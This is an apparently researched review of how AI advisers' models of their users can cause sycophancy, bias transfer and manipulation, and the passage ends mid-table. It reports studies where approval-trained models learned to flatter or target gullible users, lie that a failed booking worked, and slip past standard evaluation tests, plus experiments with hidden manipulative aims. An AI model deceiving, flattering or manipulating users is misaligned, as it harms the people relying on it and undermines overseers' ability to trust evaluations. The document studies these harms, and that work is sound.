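Many assistants store information from past conversations. This information can make a model more inclined to agree with its user, and it can also lead the model to answer factual questions incorrectly. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) count an error as caused by personalisation if the model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. They gave small open models long chat histories, then asked factual questions that were on similar topics but could not be answered from the histories. The more of the history a model received, the less accurate it became.

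One remedy is to turn personalisation off when it seems likely to do harm. A detector uses the model's internal activity to estimate the risk that the user's history is distorting a fact. If the risk is above a threshold, the system removes the history's effect on that activity. For Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved chat history, this raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.8% to 80.8%, but lowered accuracy on questions about the user from 35.6% to 25.6%. A version that made smaller adjustments when the risk was low scored 80.4% on factual questions and 34.8% on questions about the user, keeping nearly all of the benefit of personalisation.

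The 8.8% starting point greatly overstates the everyday problem because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose questions that were easy to confuse with the history and prompted the model to answer from the relevant chats. They also trained the detector on questions built the same way as the test questions, so its accuracy in ordinary conversation is unknown. The method needs access to a model's internal activity, which the developer has but outside companies usually do not.

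Sun and colleagues also simulated learning, using small models rather than people as students and larger models as teachers. Students whose teacher had a user's history ended up 10.5% less accurate on average. But they instructed the ordinary teacher to explain each answer step by step and the personalised one to answer concisely from the history, which may account for some of the difference.

The stored information may be wrong. *HaluMem* (2025) describes memory systems that invent facts about a user, record real ones incorrectly or keep conflicting versions. If an assistant mistakenly records that a doctor is a student, it could simplify its explanations for months with no sign of the error.

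### How an AI's bias reaches the user

An adviser can also pass its own biases to the people it advises. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed this process in three steps:

1. Fifty people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
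2. An image-recognition network trained on these answers said "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Another group of people judged each set, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they started working with it and 61.4% in the last block of trials.

Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated the bias in people's answers because those answers were inconsistent. When they trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. If the labels contain no other pattern, always choosing the more common one is the best way to match them. A user model trained on inconsistent decisions could turn a slight tendency into a firm classification in the same way.

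Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant increase in bias. The difference arose partly because the network's answers were more biased and partly because people were more willing to follow an AI. When participants believed that the network was another person, they answered "more sad" only 55.3% of the time in the last block.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their estimates were 0.6 points too high on average when they worked alone, and 2.7 points too high when they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had equally large effects. A user may therefore not notice that she is learning a bias from an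 AI, and asking her how much the AI influenced her may not reveal it.

Glickman and Sharot also tested images from the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. After seeing these images, participants more often chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager, while participants who saw abstract patterns did not.

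These results create a problem for advisers that correct under-reliance, because a user who follows an adviser more closely also takes on more of its bias. Correcting the user's bias can also make the joint decision worse. Suppose a doctor underestimates a risk by 10 points and an AI overestimates it by 10. Averaging the two figures gives her the right answer, but if an adviser removes only her bias, the average becomes 5 points too high.

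Von Felten argues that researchers should study human and AI biases together, as "compound human–AI bias", because they can strengthen or weaken each other. The chatbot influenced by the decoy, for example, had a bias that also needed correcting. He proposes a catalogue that matches biases in the use of AI with ways to reduce them, followed by experiments to test how well these work.

### Auditing outcomes and limiting traits

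A developer can test for unequal treatment by asking the same questions with different user profiles and comparing accuracy. Fang and colleagues recommend doing this before release, with questions whose answers should not depend on the user. Weeber and colleagues' results suggest that the test should signal identity in several ways, including through ordinary chat histories. For a bias-correcting adviser, the developer should also compare how often the system wrongly flags careful users in each group as biased.

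Audits of real conversations are harder to interpret because groups of users may talk about different things. An exploratory analysis in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with beliefs expressed by women 19 percentage points more often than with those expressed by men. But what people brought to the conversation generally affected the chatbots' responses more than who they were.

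When an audit finds a gap, further training may narrow it. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples, rewarding correct answers that were unaffected by irrelevant details about the user. For Gemma 2 2B, a 5.5-point gap between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles became a 2.3-point gap in the opposite direction, and accuracy on the emotional test rose from 53.3% to 63.7%. For Qwen3 1.7B, the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became worse at following instructions, by 4.1 and 2.1 points respectively. A model that learns to ignore personal details may also ignore some that the user wants it to consider.

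Another option is to limit which information can affect which answers. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted stored memories by area of life instead of giving the model a single list, a change that requires no retraining. Across seven models, the best version reduced the leakage of memories into unrelated answers by a modest 8.8% on average.

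Deleting stated traits such as age and nationality is less effective than it looks, because a model can infer them from the remaining text. A developer would also have to test whether the answers still vary with those traits. The test requires knowing the traits of at least some users, so a company that excludes these traits from its user model may still need to collect them, with permission, for audits.

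## Adapting to please the user instead of correcting them

An accurate model of what a user believes can also make advice worse, because the system can use it to agree with her instead of correcting her. Whether it does so depends largely on what its developer trained it to maximise.

### Approval and good decisions

An adviser built to improve decisions sends the message *m* with the highest value of Σ P(*d* | *m*, user) × U(*d*), the formula from earlier for the expected quality of the user's decision. An adviser trained on users' ratings instead sends the message with the highest expected rating *r*, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down:

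approval(*m*) = Σ P(*r* | *m*, user) × *r*

Both formulas use a model of the user, but the first predicts her decisions and the second predicts her reactions.

Suppose a doctor is convinced that a patient has pneumonia, and an AI aid correctly puts the chance of a clot at 80%. If the aid recommends a scan, she has a 70% chance of ordering one and a 62% chance of making the right decision. If it agrees with her instead, those chances fall to 10% and 26%. But she gives the aid a thumbs-up 80% of the time when it agrees and only 50% when it recommends the scan, so an aid trained on her ratings will learn to agree with her.

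Suppose that only 2% of doctors react as she does. The other 98% give a thumbs-up to the warning 75% of the time and to agreement 60% of the time. An aid that treats everyone alike will warn them all, and 74.5% of its ratings will be positive. An aid that can recognise the 2% will agree with them and warn the rest, which raises the figure to 75.1% solely by giving the 2% worse advice.

The two formulas conflict partly because people usually rate an answer as soon as they read it. If doctors rated the advice only after learning the diagnosis, and approved whenever their decision had been right, the warning would score higher under both formulas.

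### What raters reward

A common explanation for sycophancy is that the people whose judgments train AI models prefer responses that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that this preference is weak on average. The study graded three datasets in which people had chosen between AI responses. In the dataset from paid crowdworkers, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and 1.5 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries.

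Some of this preference is harmless, because users are often right. The gap matters more when the user makes an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points among the crowdworkers and −2.3 points in the five-country dataset. Chatbot Arena is the most similar of the three to a thumbs-up button, so a developer who trains on users' own ratings has more reason to worry than one who trains on the judgments of carefully instructed annotators.

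Developers also use AI models as judges during training, and a judge's instructions can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values they thought were likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to satisfy the 20 sets of instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

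Sycophancy may occur even without a reward for agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents an economic model in which it arises because users check surprising answers more carefully than answers that confirm what they think. Suppose the doctor suspects pneumonia, and checks 80% of the answers that contradict her and 20% of those that agree with her. An aid calculates a 60% chance of a clot and a 40% chance of pneumonia. If it says "clot", the chance that she catches an error is 40% × 80% = 32%. If it says "pneumonia", the chance is 60% × 20% = 12%. A company that wants a reputation for accuracy would then have a reason to make its aid tell her what she already believes.

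### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from approval. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. Training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the cycle then repeated. There were four settings:

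- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage it.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim that it had worked.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with their apparent views, however extreme.

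All the simulated users in these first tests rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Some had a background that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged their habit. The others seemed independent and approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while advising the rest appropriately. It did so even when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible. Training had produced something that worked like a user model, although nobody had built one into the system.

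Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. When 2% of the users in training were of this kind, the model's scores were the same as before training. These tests use general prompts, which lack the personal cues that triggered the behaviour. Reading real conversations would work better, but a random sample of 100 would include only two of the targeted users on average, and about 13% of such samples would include none.

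Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second was to have another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking service the model stopped lying about the booking and turned to a subtler form of deception, trying to talk users out of the trip by, for example, raising doubts about the weather.

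The experiment shows that users' approval can teach a model to target a minority of them. It doesn't show how often this happens in real products, because language models played all the users and the researchers decided which users would reward which behaviour. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from users' approval.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

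A few months later, approval ratings contributed to a problem with a real product. On 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable".

OpenAI had intended its GPT-4o update to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company explained that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, and that for this update it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a longer account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on 2 May, OpenAI said that personality problems should block future launches. It also acknowledged that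 people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice".

This is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, and it describes general flattery rather than the targeting of particular users. But it is consistent with the conflict between the two objectives, since users can give an immediate thumbs-up to an answer that serves them badly.

OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add more personalisation features that would let users control how ChatGPT behaved. These features might let a user ask for blunter advice, but a system that stores more about her may also become more likely to agree with her.

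### Memory and user profiles

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with two weeks of real conversations between 38 students and a chatbot. They gave five models information from these conversations, then asked them about ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong each time. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened without information about the user, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model received the user's past conversations or a summary of them.

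| Model | No information | Past conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile of the user had a much larger effect on agreement than the conversations it came from. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. Agreement also rose by 15 points for Llama and 9 points for Gemini when the added text was unrelated conversations with no information about the user.

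A different kind of sycophancy depended on how accurately a model could infer the user's politics. Participants rated how closely explanations of political topics from two of the models matched their own views. Past conversations made no significant difference to these ratings on average. But when a model could infer a participant's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the participant's views, on a four-point scale, than when it could infer nothing.

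Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile added only 3.9 points.

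Models also responded to how users expressed themselves. When given no user profile, they agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with messages that seemed closed to disagreement, and 14.0% of the time with messages that seemed open to it.

The way a system stores memories can make sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with giving a model the earlier conversations, in which the user had expressed a misconception. The memory systems led to more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to remember, possibly because a summary keeps the user's belief but omits the assistant's objections.

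These studies disagree about how much the effect depends on whose profile the model is given. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 57.8% of the affected questions produced sycophancy with at least three-quarters of the user profiles, and only 5.5% did so with a quarter or fewer. This suggests that a profile often makes a model more agreeable, whatever it contains. Yet Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the wrong person's profile had almost no effect. Their messages were written for particular users, so a mismatched profile may have seemed irrelevant. The AI's role may matter too. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models and found that personal details made replies more emotionally aligned with the user, while the effect on the models' independence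 of judgment varied with their role.

### Whether agreement distorts people's judgment

Sycophantic answers do harm only if people act on them, and two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether they do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

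Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imaginary conflicts. Participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

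Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart.

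| Chatbot | Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | 77% | −0.03 (not significant) |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still narrowed the gap by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from their different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no group without a chatbot. Their one-point difference could mean that endorsement made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. Conlon and Schwardmann did have such a group, but when their two chatbots are compared with each other, the more sycophantic one left the gap 0.18 standard deviations wider. On that comparison, people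 in both studies stayed closer to where they started when the chatbot was more sycophantic.

A smaller result suggests that disapproval could explain a good part of the difference. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 33% for one that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one.

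The tasks differed too. A chatbot can explain how tax brackets work, and that information can outweigh a slant in the user's favour. Conlon and Schwardmann found that choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. When a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it can offer less information beyond a verdict. Cheng and colleagues found that the endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but their moral decisions were mostly about sharing money or judging a policy, and none asked participants whether they had behaved badly.

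Moving away from an initial leaning is not always an improvement either. The ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on the questions with a correct answer, but on questions of taste or values, two people who knew what they wanted might both have drifted towards the middle.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which fits this explanation. However, Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair, so many probably didn't discount its flattery enough. Personalisation could make discounting harder, because the amount of flattery would depend on a profile the user has never seen.

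### Whether people want more agreement

If users prefer sycophantic advisers, competition between companies may favor such advisers. Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy than ordinary chatbots offer. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though the second difference was not significant at the 5% level. The researchers also sent the participants' opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance had shown no upward trend since 2024.

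People may still prefer an adviser that agrees with them somewhat to one with no slant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice. Existing products may already provide about as much agreement as people want, and people may gain nothing from more.

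What people prefer also depends on how they are asked. *LLMs as Oracles*, a 2026 study of how people use AI for personal questions, compared a model's original answers with those of a retrained version. It reports that people favoured the original when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery as well, they chose the retrained version significantly more often, though not significantly more than half the time. A developer could use a question like the second one to collect ratings that better reflect what users want in the long run.

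In the same work, people used a sycophantic, balanced or challenging AI for three weeks. Use of the AI for personal questions rose significantly only in the sycophantic group. But the trends in the three groups did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.99), so the study gives no good evidence that sycophancy made people more dependent.

### Remedies

One tested remedy is to make the user's opinion less prominent before the model answers. The UK's AI Security Institute compared yes-or-no questions with statements of the same content, on topics such as hobbies, relationships and health. For example, a user could ask whether a symptom is serious, state that it is, or say that she is convinced it is. Models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions. They were also more sycophantic when the user expressed more certainty, and when a statement was framed as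 "I believe" rather than "the user believes".

The researchers then found that telling models to turn a statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports that rephrasing statements as questions reduced sycophancy by 24%, across 440 prompts and models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users can also do this themselves. A doctor who types "Could this be anything other than pneumonia?" gives the aid less to agree with than one who types "I'm sure this is pneumonia."

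An adviser needs to know what a user believes to correct her mistake, but that knowledge could also lead it to tell her what she wants to hear. To reduce this risk, it could first choose its recommendation from the evidence alone, without seeing her opinion or profile, and then use the profile to decide how to explain the recommendation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest leaving profiles out of tasks that call for factual correction. Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect its own sycophancy by comparing its answer with the one it would give without the user's history. A difference between the two would not always be sycophancy, since a patient's allergy is a good reason to recommend a different drug. Neither proposal has been tested as a way to improve users' decisions.

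Changing the style of the advice or labelling its source does not seem to help. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants warm, humanlike replies and others neutral, machine-like ones, and endorsement affected both groups' judgments about equally. The effect was also similar whether participants believed the reply came from an AI or a person, even though they trusted the AI less.

Developers can also change what they reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for cases where the user is right and cases where she is wrong, then rebalancing the data so that it does not favour agreement when she needs correcting. They did not train a model on rebalanced data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

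Any of these remedies could go too far. Suppose users are right in 80 of 100 conversations, and an assistant agrees with all 100. If a remedy makes the assistant disagree in a random quarter of them, it will on average correct 5 mistakes and contradict 20 users who were right. The drop in agreement from 100% to 75% would look like progress, although the assistant would have become less accurate. A useful test therefore has to count unwarranted objections as well as unwarranted agreement.

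## Using a model of the user to exploit their biases

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to target susceptible users although nobody had told it to. The owner of an adviser could also do this on purpose. Suppose the maker of a medical aid earns $100 whenever a doctor orders a scan. For a patient who almost certainly has no clot, the user model predicts that the doctor will order a scan 10% of the time if the aid simply reports the low risk. If the aid first describes a similar patient whose clot another doctor missed, the prediction rises to 50%. An adviser built to help her would report the low risk. One built for profit would send the message with the highest value of

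profit(*m*) = Σ P(*d* | *m*, user) × V(*d*)

where V(*d*) is what the maker earns from decision *d*. The first message has an expected profit of $10 and the second $50. This is the formula for choosing helpful advice, with the maker's earnings in place of the quality of the decision, so a better user model serves either purpose.

### Steering people in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a system could learn to steer people from records of their ordinary choices. They worked in three steps:

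1. A neural network learned to imitate how people played a game under normal conditions.
2. A second network, the adversary, played against this imitation many times and learned which events led to the choices its designers wanted.
3. The adversary played against new people.

The imitation was necessary because the adversary needed far more practice than human volunteers could provide.

In the first game, 157 people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever their choice paid out. The adversary decided which squares would pay, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square. It still got people to choose its target square 70% of the time. It placed rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

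Someone who has seen one square give a reward and the other give none has good reason to prefer the first, so the 70% does not show that these people were biased. The adversary exploited the fact that people saw only the result of the option they chose. An adviser that decides which evidence a user sees could mislead her in a similar way without saying anything false.

The second game tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It used a model of people in general and had no information about how the individual was doing. The 139 people who played against it made slightly more errors, an average of 11.7 compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

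In the third game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries using the same model of human players. They trained one to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. They trained the other to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it left a smaller gap in earnings than either the first adversary or the random partner.

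The adversary needed a reasonably accurate model of its opponent. In simulations of the first game, an adversary trained on human choices got a model that imitated human players to choose the target 76.4% of the time. With an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm, the same model chose the target only 58.1% of the time.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to test whether such models steer people better than ordinary psychological knowledge does. It used a task like the first game, and 3,521 people each played against one of the competing algorithms, according to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. One algorithm, RaCaS, rewarded people in a regular pattern for choosing one side and interrupted the pattern when they tried the other. A designer could think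 of that tactic from the general observation that people are drawn to patterns.

### Altering explanations to help or to harm

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested the idea on an AI adviser's explanations, a setting much closer to giving advice than the games were. Li and Yin were two of the researchers who had modelled how recommendations shift people's decisions. The study used four kinds of decision: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic.

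In a study by Li and Yin, an AI recommended an answer and explained it by scoring how strongly each fact or word supported or opposed the recommendation. For each task, Li and Yin collected decisions from 42 to 80 people and trained a small neural network to predict whether a person would accept the recommendation, given the case and the scores. They then gradually changed the scores to make the decision they wanted more likely. The recommendation stayed the same, and the altered scores still had to support it overall.

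That condition is easy to meet. Suppose the AI predicts a high income, and its explanation gives education +0.5, working hours +0.3 and age −0.2, a total of +0.6. An altered explanation could give education +0.1, working hours +0.3 and age −0.3. The total is now +0.1, which still supports the prediction but gives a user much less reason to accept it. The condition does not require the scores to reflect how the AI reached its answer.

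In the helpful version, the chosen decision came from combining the AI's recommendation with what people had decided on their own, which was generally more accurate than either alone. The harmful version was meant to make people's decisions less fair. For example, the altered explanations pushed people to judge that women had low incomes and men had high ones, and that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing the two groups' rates of false positives and false negatives. The table compares the results with those for two standard types of explanation.

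| Task | AI accuracy | Accuracy of the behaviour model | Helpful version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 74% | More accurate | Less fair on false positives |
| Reoffending | 62% | 79% | More accurate | Less fair on false positives |
| Biased text | 79% | 65% | More accurate | Less fair on false negatives |
| Toxic text | 86% | 76% | No significant change | Weak evidence of less fairness (*p* < 0.1) |

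Everyone working on the same task saw the same AI predictions, so the explanations caused the differences. On toxic text, people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time, so the helpful version had little room to improve their accuracy. The harmful version significantly affected only one of the two fairness measures in each of three tasks. With eight measures in all, chance would rarely produce three such results, but the evidence is weaker than if both measures had changed significantly in each task.

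Both versions worked on the biased-text task even though the model of behaviour for that task was right only 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models described people in general, so everyone who judged the same case with the same aim in mind could have received the same altered explanation.

Participants rated the altered explanations about the same as ordinary ones for transparency, usefulness, trust and several other qualities. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The ratings are indirect evidence for this, because each person saw only one type of explanation and the questionnaire had no question about whether it seemed altered. People who could compare two explanations of the same case might be more likely to notice. But a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would probably not detect the alterations.

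*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion that adapts to people's bodily signals without their being told, describes earlier experiments in which chatbots asked for charitable donations. Changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's ratings of trust and empathy, but had no consistent effect on their donations.

The helpful explanations were as artificial as the harmful ones. In both versions, the scores started at random values and were adjusted towards whatever the model predicted would have the intended effect. A doctor who read such an explanation would learn nothing about why a diagnostic aid had flagged a possible clot, even if the explanation led her to the right diagnosis.

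### Advisers with hidden aims

Chat assistants can influence people over a whole conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary problems with GPT-4o. The problems were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that showed signs of being a scam or a cheap one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options before and after at least ten turns of conversation.

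One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Assistant | Money: to harmful | Money: to best | Emotional: to harmful | Emotional: to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
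| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches on the money problems (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim), but the gap is large in both sets.

Participants may have been easier to mislead than they would be in a shop, because the products were fictional and had no brand names, so they could not draw on what they already knew, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. All three assistants, including the neutral one, had the results of the participant's personality test. The differences between them therefore show the effect of a hidden aim, but not how much the personal information helped.

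*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which Google DeepMind studied Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model from late 2025, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two fictional food supplements. One group then read cards that favoured one side, while the others talked to the AI, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. The researchers instructed the model not to deceive people or invent facts in one AI group, and to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in the other.

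The next table shows how many people changed sides, among those who at first disagreed with the side they were about to hear.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, the AI was clearly more persuasive than the cards, and using the tactics did not make it significantly more so. On health, the AI was more persuasive than the cards only when it used the tactics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made it repetitive on medical topics, and the health cards were unusually persuasive because they took the form of user reviews.

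The AI also influenced some decisions involving small sums of real money. In the finance task, 52% of people who had read the cards risked a bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 60% and 62% in the two groups that had talked to the AI. In the policy and health tasks, the AI did not significantly change how many people gave up part of their bonus for a donation or a trial of the supplement.

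These results are about influence in general, since moving from a safe fund to a risky one is not necessarily a mistake. Results for participants in India differed significantly from those for participants in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model of how one population responds may not apply to another.

Both studies found that an AI given only a hidden aim was often about as effective as one also given a list of tactics. Akbulut and colleagues left highly personalised manipulation for future work, so their AI changed people's minds without having profiles of them. The owner of a popular assistant may therefore be able to influence many users while knowing little about each one.

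### What personal information adds

The most widely cited evidence that personal information makes an AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people had short online debates on topics such as school uniforms with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents had information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side after the debate, compared with a human opponent who had no personal information.

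| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with it | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% figure compares an AI that had personal information with a human who had none, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a human with an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the information's effect. The original paper reported that this difference was significant (*p* = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* that this result came from a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (*p* = 0.07). The experiment was too small to tell whether the information helped a great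 deal or not at all.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) still uses the uncorrected reading, citing the 81.2% figure as evidence of a consensus on the "decisive role of personalization".

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. It measured agreement on a 100-point scale and had enough participants to detect a small effect. To personalise the persuasion, the researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons for holding it. In some versions, they also trained models on this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age and party. The table compares the average benefit of personalisation with that of other changes.

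| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
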